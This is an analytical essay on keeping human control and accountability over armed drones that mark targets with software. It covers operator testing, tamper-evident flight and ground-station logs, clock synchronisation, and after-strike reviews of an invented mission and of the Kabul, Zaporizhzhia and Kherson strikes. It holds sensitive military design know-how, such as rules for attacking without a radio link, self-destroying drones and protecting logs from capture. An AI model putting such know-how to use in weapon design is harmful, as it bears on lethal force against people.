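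Operators who know a test contains planted errors will be more suspicious than usual. The unit can reduce this problem by also inserting a few false markings into ordinary unarmed training flights, without announcing when. It should tell operators their results, including how often they rejected correct markings, because someone who has just missed a planted error may start to reject everything.

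An operator's pass should expire when the developers change the recogniser, the screen or the target profile, or when the mission moves to different ground. Even a small update can make the software stop misidentifying harvesters and start misidentifying lorries.

Every operator may fail the test. In Mercado's experiment, people with the screen that showed the most information still accepted 19 per cent of the wrong plans, and this test allows only 1 per cent. If every operator does fail, the commander should treat the operator's approval as too weak a safeguard by itself and require independent evidence, such as radar signals traced to the vehicle, before any attack. If the drone cannot obtain such evidence, it should fly the mission unarmed.

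## Recording what the drone and the operator did

An operator who passes the test has shown good judgement in front of an examiner, but the reviewer of a real strike needs a record that the drone and the ground station made at the time, because hindsight can distort the operator's memory.

### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Larger aircraft have had flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements, including the pilots' control movements and the autopilot's settings (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*). An ethical black box would also record the decisions the robot's software made, ideally with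 the reasons. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposed that it also store what the robot displayed to its user and whether the robot's network connection was working.

Both kinds of recorder overwrite their oldest data when they are full. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, but a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds, which would not cover the mission's 40 seconds without a link. Investigators of major aviation accidents collect information only to improve safety, and nobody may use it to punish individuals. A court may also need a drone's log as evidence, so the people it records have more reason to tamper with it.

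The 2022 paper includes a draft standard for recording data from social robots, such as care robots. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. The suggested defaults are a motor and sensor reading every two seconds and a camera image every ten. At 25 m per second, a drone would fly 250 m between images. The fields for images, decisions and reasons are optional, so a drone could meet the standard without recording why it marked a vehicle.

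Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the researchers built and tested model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident with a powered exoskeleton that they staged in February 2024. Volunteers acted out a scuffle between two warehouse workers and a later fall by the one wearing the exoskeleton. Two investigators who did not know the script then interviewed the witnesses and read the log, which was designed to record 12 values a second.

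A fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so the investigators could not say with confidence whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. They worked out that the exoskeleton had lost power before the fall, because every value had dropped to zero. But a broken recorder could also have produced the zeros, and their debriefing led to a recommendation for a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. On the mission drone, a heartbeat from the recogniser would show whether it had marked no vehicle or was not running. The investigators also found the raw numbers hard to interpret and wanted a tool to play them back. The study staged only one accident and had no second team investigating without the log, so it cannot show how much the recorder improved the investigation.

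### What the log has to contain

Most drones already record some flight data. *FAIR^2 Drones* (2026), a proposed standard for wildlife research data, lists position, altitude, speed, camera direction and battery level as typical, and notes that researchers can easily retrieve the logs of common open-source flight software. Such a log would show where the mission drone flew, but almost nothing about the marking or the approval.

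Aviv Bar Zohar, a legal researcher, lists better questions in *Хто відповідає, коли автономний дрон помиляється?* ("Who answers when an autonomous drone errs?"): What was the last meaningful human decision? What was the weapon permitted to do, and what did it do? Answering them for the farm machine requires the event log to include at least the following:

| Item | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
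| Sensor frames | To see whether anyone could have recognised the farm machine, and whether people were near it |
| Software and model version | To test the recogniser that flew, since a later update may have removed the fault |
| Target profile | To tell whether the software misread the vehicle or the profile was so broad that it fitted a harvester |
| Alternatives considered | To learn whether "farm machine" came second, and whether the drone could have looked from behind |
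| Confidence over time | To find out whether the score fell between approval and attack |
| What the screen showed | To judge the operator by the information the operator had |
| Operator inputs | To establish who approved, rejected or withdrew what, and when |
| Link state | To know whether the operator could still have stopped the attack |
| Working agreement and orders in force | To compare what each person and the drone did with what they were allowed to do |

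A single confidence score, saved at the moment of approval, would not reveal a later fall, for which the working agreement has no rule.

The log should record who gave each operator input, since an entry such as "approved at console 2" does not identify the person. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a list of amendments to the US defence bill, contains a pilot programme on technology for identifying who authorised a consequential action, though the programme's stated purpose is security.

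Two US Senate bills from June 2026, Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* and Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions in enough detail for a review after an attack. Schiff's bill would also forbid an unmanned weapon that has lost its link from selecting and attacking targets that no authorised operator has chosen. Rule 7 of the working agreement appears to satisfy this, but an inspector could confirm compliance only from the recorded link state and approval.

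*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar record-keeping duty in its draft of the annual defence bill. The House committee's version was less specific, and the Senate text faced an uncertain path through Congress. Neither Schiff's nor Kelly's bill lists the operator's display among the things to record. A court might interpret "enough detail" to include the display, but a contractor trying to save money might interpret the phrase more narrowly.

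### Why the screen belongs in the log

Suppose the drone stored a sharp picture that clearly shows a harvester's folded arm, but the radio link carried a compressed copy and the operator had zoomed out to watch the road. A reviewer with only the drone's data would wrongly conclude that the operator overlooked the arm, when the screen never showed it clearly. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the screen displayed "Farm machine: 74 in 100" for half a minute and nothing recorded it, the operator could say that the screen showed only "91%".

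The ground station can record the screen as video, or it can save the data, the layout and the version of the display software so that the screen can be redrawn later. Redrawing takes less storage but may not show that a window froze or covered a warning. A reasonable compromise is to save the data continuously and take a screenshot whenever the operator approves, rejects or withdraws something. These records show what information was available to the operator, but not whether the operator noticed it.

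### Explanations produced afterwards

A week after the flight, an investigator might run the recorded picture through an explanation program and get a heat map or a fluent paragraph about the tracks. Either may be useful, but it is new analysis, and the recogniser may have changed since the flight. The log should therefore keep what the software computed at the time, such as the scores for each vehicle type and the rule checks before the attack. Investigators should label anything produced later with its date and the software used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which covers AI agents in general, also recommends that developers log plans that the software rejected. Charisi and colleagues want the black box to store the internal states of a robot's ethical governor so that investigators can trace a wrong decision. On the mission drone, however, these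 records would reveal only faults in the attack rules.

Replaying the original recogniser on the original frames is the best of the later methods. It lets engineers repeat the patch-covering test on the same picture that the software got wrong. But a replay is exact only if investigators can fix the model, the software and every random element, as Du and Chen (2026) point out in their paper on *Audita*, an audit system for groups of robots and software agents. Even running several replays at once can change how the computer rounds numbers, which might matter for a vehicle that scored just above the threshold for marking. The developer therefore has to keep a working copy of each version that flew.

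### Putting several clocks on one timeline

The drone and the ground station each have a clock. Suppose the operator withdraws an approval at 14:03:20.0 by the ground clock, and the drone releases its weapon at 14:03:19.5 by its own. The withdrawal seems to have come half a second too late. But if the drone's clock was one second behind the ground clock, the release came half a second after the withdrawal, and the drone may have failed to act on the order.

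The two computers can measure the difference by exchanging messages. The ground station sends one at *t*₁ and the drone receives it at *t*₂. The drone replies at *t*₃ and the ground station receives the reply at *t*₄, with each computer using its own clock. The drone's clock then differs from the ground clock by

*d* = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2

With times of 10.00, 9.10, 9.12 and 10.22 seconds, *d* is −1.00, so the drone's clock is one second slow. The formula assumes that both messages took equally long to arrive. They spent 0.20 seconds in transit in total, so the error in *d* is at most 0.10 seconds, which is small enough to show that the release followed the withdrawal. The drone should also log when each order arrives. A reviewer can then compare arrival and release on one clock, provided the drone's log survives.

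Many drones set their clocks from satellite signals, which an enemy can fake, so the recorder needs its own clock and should number its entries. The draft standard has separate fields for the robot's time and the recorder's, and its sample log accidentally shows why numbering helps. The commands "Halt" and "Run" have the same time stamp, presumably because of a copying mistake, although "Run" appears among entries made about ten seconds later. The time stamps don't show which command came last, but the sequence of entries does.

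### Making alterations visible

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that someone can alter an unsecured drone log to hide the cause of an incident. The draft standard for black boxes gives each entry a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. The type it specifies reveals accidental damage but does not protect against deliberate forgery, because a person who changes an entry can calculate a matching checksum.

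A chained cryptographic hash gives better protection. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. The recorder calculates the hash of each entry *r* together with the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

If someone changes the score in entry 500 from 0.62 to 0.91, hash 500 no longer matches, and correcting that hash makes hash 501 wrong. But a forger who controls the whole file can recalculate every later hash, so someone else must hold a copy of a recent one. *Spectrum of Liability* (2026), which deals with radio evidence from incidents at sea, combines a hash chain with time stamps from an outside service so third parties can check the contents and the time.

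A forger can also cut off the end of the log, because the remaining chain is still valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents, tested mainly on synthetic tasks, that needs copies on another machine to detect this if an attacker has taken over the machine holding the log. The ground station could send the drone's latest hash to an outside body every ten seconds. If that body holds a hash from 14:03:20 and the unit later produces a log that ends at 14:03:05, entries are missing. This does not protect entries from the 40 seconds without a link, when the drone cannot send hashes. The recorder can partly protect these entries by sealing each one with a new secret key and erasing the old key, so that someone who seizes the drone later cannot forge earlier entries.

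Du and Chen add a requirement that each sender sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acts on. On the mission drone, the weapon release would cite the approval, the approval would cite the marking, and the marking would cite the camera frame. If someone deletes evidence, the result is a finding of uncertainty rather than an acquittal. The guarantees assume that all influence passes through the recorded channel, which is an optimistic assumption for a military headquarters. For example, if the commander tells the operator in person to hurry up, the log will contain only a quick approval.

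An intact chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the recorder sealed them. If a faulty program wrote "link working" while the link was silent, the chain will preserve that false entry.

### Who keeps the log

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that people trust a flight recorder because people other than the crew built it, sealed it and control its opening. It compares a log written by the operator's own software to a logbook kept by the crew, which may be honest but rests on the crew's word. The paper proposes adding a protected chip that confirms which software wrote the log.

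The unit that flew the mission should therefore not hold the only copy of the log or decide what to delete. An office outside its chain of command, such as a military prosecutor's, could receive the log on the day of the flight. The unit would keep a read-only copy, because it has to decide whether to fly the same software the next morning. Any weapon release should also stop the recorder from overwriting the minutes before the release.

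A military prosecutor is independent of the unit but not of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a state can hold all the evidence international law would require without disclosing any of it at home. A parliamentary committee could at least receive the logs' hashes. These reveal nothing useful about the mission, but if the ministry produces a log years later, the committee can use the hash to check that it has not been changed.

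### What fits through the radio link

The following figures are illustrative. The search lasts 15 minutes. Video at 4 Mbit/s produces 450 MB, and the rest of the log, at 20 kB/s, produces 18 MB. A memory card can easily hold both. Suppose the radio has 100 kbit/s to spare for the log while it carries the operator's live picture. Sending the 18 MB then takes 24 minutes, and sending the full-quality video would take ten hours.

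The log therefore grows faster than the drone can send it. If the drone sends the oldest entries first and loses its link for 40 seconds, about 10.75 MB will have arrived after 15 minutes. The missing 7.25 MB will cover the last six minutes, which a reviewer most wants to see.

The drone should instead send a summary of perhaps 2 kB/s, with its position, current task, markings, scores, received orders and latest hash. This takes 16 of the 100 kbit/s. The rest is enough to send a 100 kB still picture in about ten seconds, so the drone can send one picture per marking if it presents a vehicle every two minutes.

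| Where the record is | What it contains | If the drone is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station, from the start | Orders, working agreement, target profile, copy of the software, operator inputs, the screen and the video as received | Survives |
| Ground station, sent live | The summary, and one still picture for each marking | Survives up to the last moment of contact |
| Drone only | Full-quality video and the detailed log | Lost, unless someone recovers the memory |

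After the 40 seconds of silence, the drone has 80 kB of summary to send, which takes about eight seconds alongside the new entries. It should first send anything about a weapon release. An enemy can locate a drone by its radio signals when it transmits live. A commander who orders radio silence to prevent this also accepts having less evidence if the drone does not return.

### Drones that destroy themselves

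The mission drone can fly home after releasing a weapon, but many cheaper attack drones dive into the target and explode, which usually destroys their memory. Investigators may recover some data from the wreckage, but a designer cannot rely on this.

The loss is tolerable while the link works, because the ground station can withhold the approval button until the drone has sent the picture, the scores and the software version for the marked vehicle. The summary then continues almost until impact. Rule 7 is much harder to defend without a link. Suppose the operator approves the attack, the link fails 10 seconds later, and the drone hits something 20 seconds after that. The ground station has a record of the approval, but not of whether the score fell, a person appeared, or the drone hit the approved vehicle or the one beside it.

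A second drone could film the attack, but this requires another aircraft, and jamming could cut off both. The drone could drop a small memory capsule before the dive, but somebody has to find it, and the enemy may find it first. When the target is a parked vehicle on farmland, the commander should probably forbid this kind of drone to continue an attack without a link. This rule has a real disadvantage, since it lets an enemy stop attacks by jamming. For an interceptor that rams an incoming attack drone far from people, losing the last few seconds of the log matters much less.

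If an army allows attacks that destroy the drone's log, the missing log should not count in the unit's favour. Otherwise, a crew that expects to be questioned about an attack has a reason to choose a drone that leaves no log. The missing log does not prove guilt either, because the weapon destroys itself in normal use. The commander should have to explain why the mission needed a drone that could not preserve its log.

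### Capture and cost

Anyone who captures a drone's log could learn where the crew launched it, what it looks for and which areas it avoids. Keeping the file format secret gives little protection. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026) mentions researchers who worked out the format of the flight records from a DJI Phantom III, a commercial drone, and decoded them.

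Strong encryption protects the log only if the key that opens it is not on board. The recorder can encrypt each block of data with a public key, while a custodian on the ground keeps the matching private key. An enemy who captures the drone then gets a log that even the drone's own computer cannot read. Because the drone cannot read this log either, it needs a separate, short working memory to explain its actions during the flight, and it should erase that memory as it goes. If the private key is lost, nobody can read the log, so several officers should each hold part of the key, with any two parts enough to open the log. Wiping the memory in a crash, which some commanders may prefer, protects secrets only slightly better than good encryption and always destroys the evidence.

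Recorders also cost money. In *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (2026), practitioners who deal with drone incidents reported that many $50 drones store no flight data. Suppose an attack drone costs $500 and a sealed recorder adds $25. A $5 million budget would then buy about 9,520 drones instead of 10,000, a shortfall that a brigade under attack would notice.

The objection is weaker for a drone whose software marks targets, because it already carries a computer and some memory. The extra cost is mainly the protected chip and the people who keep and read the logs. The ground station's recorder serves hundreds of flights, so its cost per drone is small. An army could reasonably require a ground record for every armed drone and an onboard recorder wherever software marks the targets. If it cannot afford the onboard recorder, it can buy a simpler drone and let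 the operator find the target in the live picture, since the ground station then records nearly everything the operator based the decision on.

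## Reviewing a lethal decision afterwards

With the logs from the drone and the ground station, an army can hold an after-the-fact review, an inquiry into what happened, whether it was lawful and who must answer for it. For the strike on the farm machine, the reviewers would work in this order:

1. Secure the records.
2. Rebuild the timeline.
3. Establish what each person could know at each moment.
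4. Replay the software on the recorded inputs.
5. Change one factor at a time and see whether the result changes.
6. Assign each failure to the orders, the design, the training or the operation.

The third step comes before the replay because people who have watched the software fail a dozen times struggle to imagine that nobody expected the failure.

### The records and the timeline

The mission drone flew home, so the reviewers have its full log as well as the ground station's. They should secure both on the same day, together with the developer's copy of the software that flew. They also need records the unit does not hold, such as a neighbour's phone video, photographs of the wreck and the farmer's account, if the farmer survived. They should interview the operator twice, before and after playing back the recording, because someone who has watched a recording may later remember the recording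 instead of the original scene.

After putting both clocks on one timeline, the reviewers find the following.

| Time | Event | What the operator could see or do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The drone marks the vehicle with a score of 91% | See it from the front, then approve, reject or ask for a view from behind |
| 8 s | The operator approves the attack | Withdraw the approval |
| 9 s | The link fails | See only the last picture |
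| 20 s | The score falls to 55% | Nothing |
| 41 s | The drone destroys the vehicle | Nothing |
| 49 s | The link returns | See the wreck |

The operator had eight seconds to decide and one second to change course. The approval was 33 seconds old when the drone struck, and it would have lasted until 68 s. Rule 7 of the working agreement let the drone continue an approved attack without a link, and the clinic was 1,900 m away. If the operator identified the vehicle from the picture, as rule 3 requires, nobody broke the agreement. The strike fails only the separate check that the destroyed object was of the ordered type.

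No rule covered the score's fall to 55 per cent at 20 s, although it greatly reduced the probability that the vehicle was a target. In the developers' test, a score of 55 per cent was about 1.2 times as common among targets as among other vehicles. If one vehicle in 50 is a target, the earlier method gives odds of about 1.2 to 49, a probability of 2 per cent, down from 17 per cent when the operator approved. Even if one vehicle in ten is a target, the probability drops from 53 to 12 per cent. If the weapon took two seconds to reach the vehicle, the drone could have turned away at any time in the 19 seconds after the score fell.

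### Judging on what people could know

The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The usual precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him through it. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in retrospect, but acquitted him on that charge because the danger had seemed real to him. The United Kingdom adopted a similar standard in a statement when ratifying the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1998.

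An operator's honest belief does not always justify a strike. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. An operator who had time to request and wait for a view from behind, but didn't, may not have met that standard.

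Hindsight makes this standard hard to apply. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people the same account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not. Reviewers who know that the vehicle was a harvester will likewise find its folded arm obvious in the first picture. They also know that the link came back eight seconds after the strike, so waiting seems almost harmless. At 41 s, nobody knew when the link would return, and it might have stayed down for another hour.

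A partial remedy is to mix the recording of the screen, up to the eighth second, with other cases and show them to qualified operators who do not know the outcome. If 18 out of 20 also approve, the fault probably lies more in the screen or the training than in this operator. If only two approve, the operator has more to explain. Twenty people give only a rough estimate, since 18 approvals are compatible with a true approval rate of about 68 to 99 per cent. An approval can also be unreasonable even if most operators agree with it, because the army may have trained all of them badly.

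The standard is even harder to apply to the moment when the score fell. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. At 20 s the drone's computer had data that gave strong grounds for doubt, but nothing became apparent to any person. A court therefore has no person's judgement to examine for the next 21 seconds. The reviewers have to examine the judgement of the people who decided, before the flight, how the drone would respond to such data.

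### Kabul: a child on the video

An American drone crew and its analysts made a similar mistake in Kabul on 29 August 2021, although no software label misled them. Three days earlier, a bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. US forces had intelligence about an attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and they followed one for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, the team thought a laptop bag he received from his boss matched the airport bomber's methods, and mistook his water containers for explosives. The drone's missile killed Ahmadi and nine other people, seven of them children.

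The defence secretary ordered a review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who had no direct connection to operations in Afghanistan. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page public summary, the investigators questioned 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on earlier reviews. They found no violation of the law and blamed execution errors, communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes. Janes quotes Said as having no reason to doubt the intelligence itself. He thought the error was in linking it to a specific house and car.

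Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports investigator Sami Said's view that the team's conclusion was wrong but "not unreasonable" given the information it had. It is hard to decide what information the team had, because the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch and nobody noticed, as CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* (2021) reports. According to Just Security, Said later acknowledged to The New York Times that two children and four adults were visible with nine seconds to go, but he thought they too were easy to miss.

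Said may well be right about the people at the screens, who were watching a small picture under great pressure. Just Security makes a stronger case against the military as an institution, which could have assigned trained staff to look for children after two decades of criticism that its strikes killed them. Press reports also suggest that CIA analysts had signs of children at the house, but were working elsewhere and could not get the warning through in time.

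Reviewers who ask only what reached each person can therefore clear everyone even when the organisation as a whole had the warning. They also need to ask why existing information did not reach the person deciding. For the farm machine, that information was the 55 per cent, which existed on board but could not reach the operator.

Said recommended better sharing of information, a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike, and a "red team" whose members argue against the prevailing interpretation. He left any discipline to the commanders. At a briefing in December 2021 (US Department of Defense, *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*), Kirby confirmed that the two generals responsible had not recommended punishing anyone and that the defence secretary was not calling for further measures. He described a breakdown in process rather than negligence or poor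 leadership.

The military's first accounts were much less accurate than Said's. Two days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". Officials also said that a second explosion probably meant there was a bomb in the car, whereas Said's review attributed it to something like a gas tank. Civilian experts consulted by American newspapers had soon pointed out that nearby trees still had leaves and walls still stood. An army should therefore not decide whether to hold a full review based only on the unit's own first look at a strike.

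### Replaying the software

To replay the strike on the farm machine, engineers feed the recorded camera frames to the version of the recogniser used on the flight. The replay must reproduce the original scores of 91 per cent at 0 s and 55 per cent at 20 s. If it doesn't, the software, its settings or the frames differ from those of the flight, and the engineers have to find the difference before they test anything else.

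They can then look for the cause of the fall. Perhaps the drone turned towards the vehicle and the shadow looked shorter from the new angle. Next, they change one factor at a time and keep the rest as recorded. The tests might give these results for the invented mission.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the shadow from the first pictures | The drone does not mark the vehicle |
| Stop any attack when the link fails | The drone breaks off at 9 s |
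| Break off if the score falls below 80% | The drone breaks off by 20 s |
| Let an approval last 30 seconds instead of 60 | The drone breaks off at 38 s |
| Keep the link working | The operator sees the fall at 20 s and can withdraw the approval |

Any one of the first four changes would have prevented this strike, so each points to a cause. The tests do not show how to divide responsibility. They also cannot show what the operator would have done with a working link, although the reviewers could again ask operators who do not know the outcome what they would have done.

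A replay is exact only up to the moment when the drone would have behaved differently. If the drone breaks off at 20 s, there are no recorded pictures from its new path, so the engineers have to simulate what its camera would have seen. The first row has a similar but smaller problem, because an edited picture differs from any the camera took.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose that either the shadow or the raised frame was enough to trigger the marking. Removing only one would leave the other to trigger it, so neither would appear to be a cause. Engineers have to remove both to discover this. Ten suspected factors make 45 pairs to test, so engineers will usually start with the most likely ones.

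A rule that would have prevented one accident may still be a bad rule, so the engineers should test the 80 per cent limit on recorded approaches to real targets. If it would have stopped 15 attacks out of 100, the commander has to decide whether the added safety is worth losing those attacks. It probably is for a parked vehicle, because the drone can circle and send its request again.

### Zaporizhzhia: code without a recording

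Investigators of the strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had much less evidence. The drone exploded near a gas station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts and officials believe that software chose the target. They say people programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and then pick its own aim point, such as a propane tank.

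The recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the roughly six aircraft in the group was transmitting, which is good evidence that nobody was flying them by radio. It doesn't establish that they chose their targets, because a drone can follow a stored route to fixed coordinates without a radio. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a similar inference about another Russian drone, the V2U, based on its missing communication parts and capable onboard computer. But it adds that observers had also seen the V2U select targets independently.

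The investigators also found a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin. It can recognise targets, but it can also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and this one contained terrain images for that purpose. The code is the strongest evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* explains that the computers were not encrypted, so investigators could read which kinds of object the developers had trained the software to attack.

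The code shows what the drone could do, but investigators would need its camera frames and scores to establish what it did on 6 July. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware mentions a recording of them. The New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and their article did not show the wreck of the one that killed the three people. The finding about that drone therefore rests on Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. Russia probably sent drones built to choose their own aim points, but there is some doubt about whether this one had chosen an aim point before it crashed.

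The cause of the deaths is a separate question. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and never reached its intended target. Tom's Hardware reports that it hit the wall of an apartment building above people who were sheltering. It might have hit the same wall even if a person had chosen its aim point. A reviewer should therefore test the choice of target and the failure to clear the building separately, as two possible faults.

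Investigators could also run the recovered code on an identical computer, which costs a few hundred dollars, and test it on pictures of the gas station taken from the direction of approach. If the software marked the propane tanks, the Ukrainian account would be more convincing, though the test would show only what the software is able to do. People chose to send the drones to a gas station, and a court can examine that decision whatever the software did next.

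### Who answers for the farm machine?

The full log of the invented mission lets the reviewers assign the failures more exactly than anyone could in Zaporizhzhia.

The operator answers for the approval at 8 s, and how serious that is depends largely on what the screen showed. If it showed "Farm machine: 74 in 100" and offered a view from behind, an operator who approved within eight seconds would need a very good reason, such as a friendly aircraft about to come within range. If it showed only "Air-defence vehicle, 91%", the operator had some excuse for believing it, and the designers would have to explain why they displayed a score from a balanced test as if it were a probability in the field. The operator does not answer for the fall in the score in either case, because it happened after the link had failed.

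The commander is responsible for the orders. In Rule 7, the commander accepted the risk that nobody could stop an approved attack, and letting an approval last 60 seconds made the period of risk longer. The commander may have had a good military reason for both. But someone who lets a drone attack while it is out of contact should at least ask what it will do if the evidence changes, and the working agreement contains no answer.

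The designers are responsible for software that calculated a much lower score but had no way to act on it. They would have seen scores rise and fall in every test flight, so they were better placed than the commander to foresee the problem. They may argue that nobody ordered such a function, while the commander may say he was never told it was needed. The reviewers can probably settle this with documents. The commander bears more of the responsibility if he signed for a test report that described the changing scores, and the designers bear more if they left the changes out of the report.

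The training may also have been at fault. The operator passed a test on what the drone does in 20 simulated link failures. If none of these included a falling score, the unit certified the operator without showing them that the drone would continue at 55 per cent. The person who designed the test has to explain that omission.

A new rule could make an approval lapse if, for longer than one second, the score stays more than 10 points below the value the operator saw. The delay prevents a single blurred frame from ending an attack. The rule is better than a fixed limit of 80 per cent because it ties the approval to the evidence the operator relied on. It would not have made the original approval sound, since even with a score of 91 per cent the vehicle was probably not a target.

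None of this means anyone committed a crime. A soldier who did not intend to attack a civilian object can still make a culpable mistake that deserves retraining or loss of command. If reviewers consider only criminal guilt, they may overlook most of the decisions that led to the strike.

### Does the record push the blame downwards?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the idea that an operator can become a "moral crumple zone". One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light indicated that a valve had received the order to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Much of the early blame fell on them.

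A detailed log could make reviewers more likely to blame only the operator. It records the operator's name and the time of approval to a tenth of a second, while rule 7 may have been adopted in a meeting that nobody recorded. A superior officer who wants a quick result will find the operator's mistake in minutes and may never look for the others.

The same log also protects the operator, but only for what happened after the approval. It records that the link failed at 9 s and the score fell at 20 s, so the operator could not have known about the fall. Without a log, the commander could suggest that the operator had watched the score fall and done nothing. For the first eight seconds, however, the log may be the main evidence against the operator.

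It would be better to record the earlier decisions as carefully as the operator's inputs. The commander's staff would enter who proposed rule 7, who chose 60 seconds and what test results those people had seen. These entries would be time-stamped and held by an outside party, as the operator's inputs are. This would make the comparison fairer. However, senior people would have to keep evidence against themselves, and they could always hold the real discussion off the record. Reviewers should therefore treat an important decision with no named author as a failure by the person who had the power to make it.

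Armies could also separate the inquiry that improves safety from the one that considers punishment, as aviation does. People speak more freely if nobody can use their words against them. But the family of a farmer killed in a strike would be unlikely to accept a rule that kept the drone's whole log out of court. A reasonable division would protect witnesses' statements to the safety inquiry but give the log to both inquiries.

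No one was punished for the drone strike in Kabul, including the people nearest the weapon. An army should protect its operators from unfair blame, but it should also ask their superiors to account for the orders, the staffing and the flow of information.

### Kherson: intent without a defendant

Sometimes the operator is the right person to blame. In the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian operators have used small drones with live cameras to attack civilians. Human Rights Watch cites city figures of at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured between May and mid-December 2024, and describes attacks on ambulances and on people cycling, walking or driving.

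An opinion piece in Slugger O'Toole (2026), a Northern Irish political blog, recounts how a drone followed a 52-year-old market trader named Yuriy on 4 August 2026. He held up a handful of garlic to show its camera that he sold vegetables, but the drone exploded and wounded him. An operator with a live picture could hardly have mistaken him for a soldier, and no software made the decision. With only one video, someone can still claim that the picture was poor or a command came late, so the pattern across attacks matters. A UN commission of inquiry drew on more than 300 videos and over 600 posts on the messaging service Telegram, many of which Russian units had published themselves. In May 2025 it found that the attacks deliberately targeted civilians as part of a coordinated state policy and amounted to crimes against humanity, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine destroys Russian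 drone unit after Kherson infant killed*.

Prosecution has made little progress. According to Slugger O'Toole, Ukrainian prosecutors named ten servicemen of one Russian regiment in June 2026 and served notices of suspicion in their absence. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory but little prospect of bringing the men to trial. A new special tribunal deals with the decision to invade and with senior leaders, so it does not cover the operators.

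The piece concludes that the "responsibility gap" has become an enforcement gap. That is true of Kherson, where the evidence points to human intent but no court can reach the suspects. The responsibility gap remains in the invented mission, where a court could summon everyone involved and still struggle to say whose decision caused the strike. A better log would help far more in that case than in Kherson.

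### Who can obtain the records

The military can obtain its own records fastest. A commander can order the unit to hand over its logs, and an inspector like Said can question people under oath and read secret intelligence. But the military is then investigating itself and deciding what others may learn. In the Kabul case, the full report went to the chain of command, which also decided on discipline, while the public received the one-page summary.

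Courts can force the release of some of the rest. The New York Times obtained the video of the strike by suing under the US Freedom of Information Act, according to The National Interest's *Pentagon Releases Video of Kabul Air Strike That Killed Ten Civilians* (2022). A year later, another lawsuit produced 66 partly redacted pages from an earlier military investigation, JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) reports. The pages contradicted the public account on an important point. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, citing the newspaper, says that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and had concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. The Pentagon did not officially acknowledge civilian deaths until mid-September. Neither lawsuit produced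 the full record, and both depended on a newspaper with the money and patience to sue.

Parliamentary committees may see secret material but often cannot discuss it. A Pentagon official promised the Senate Armed Services Committee a thorough investigation and accounting of the Kabul strike. Adam Schiff, then chair of the House Intelligence Committee, was unconvinced that the public summary provided real accountability. He said it left serious concerns unaddressed, apparently with secret briefings in mind, and voters could not judge whether he was right.

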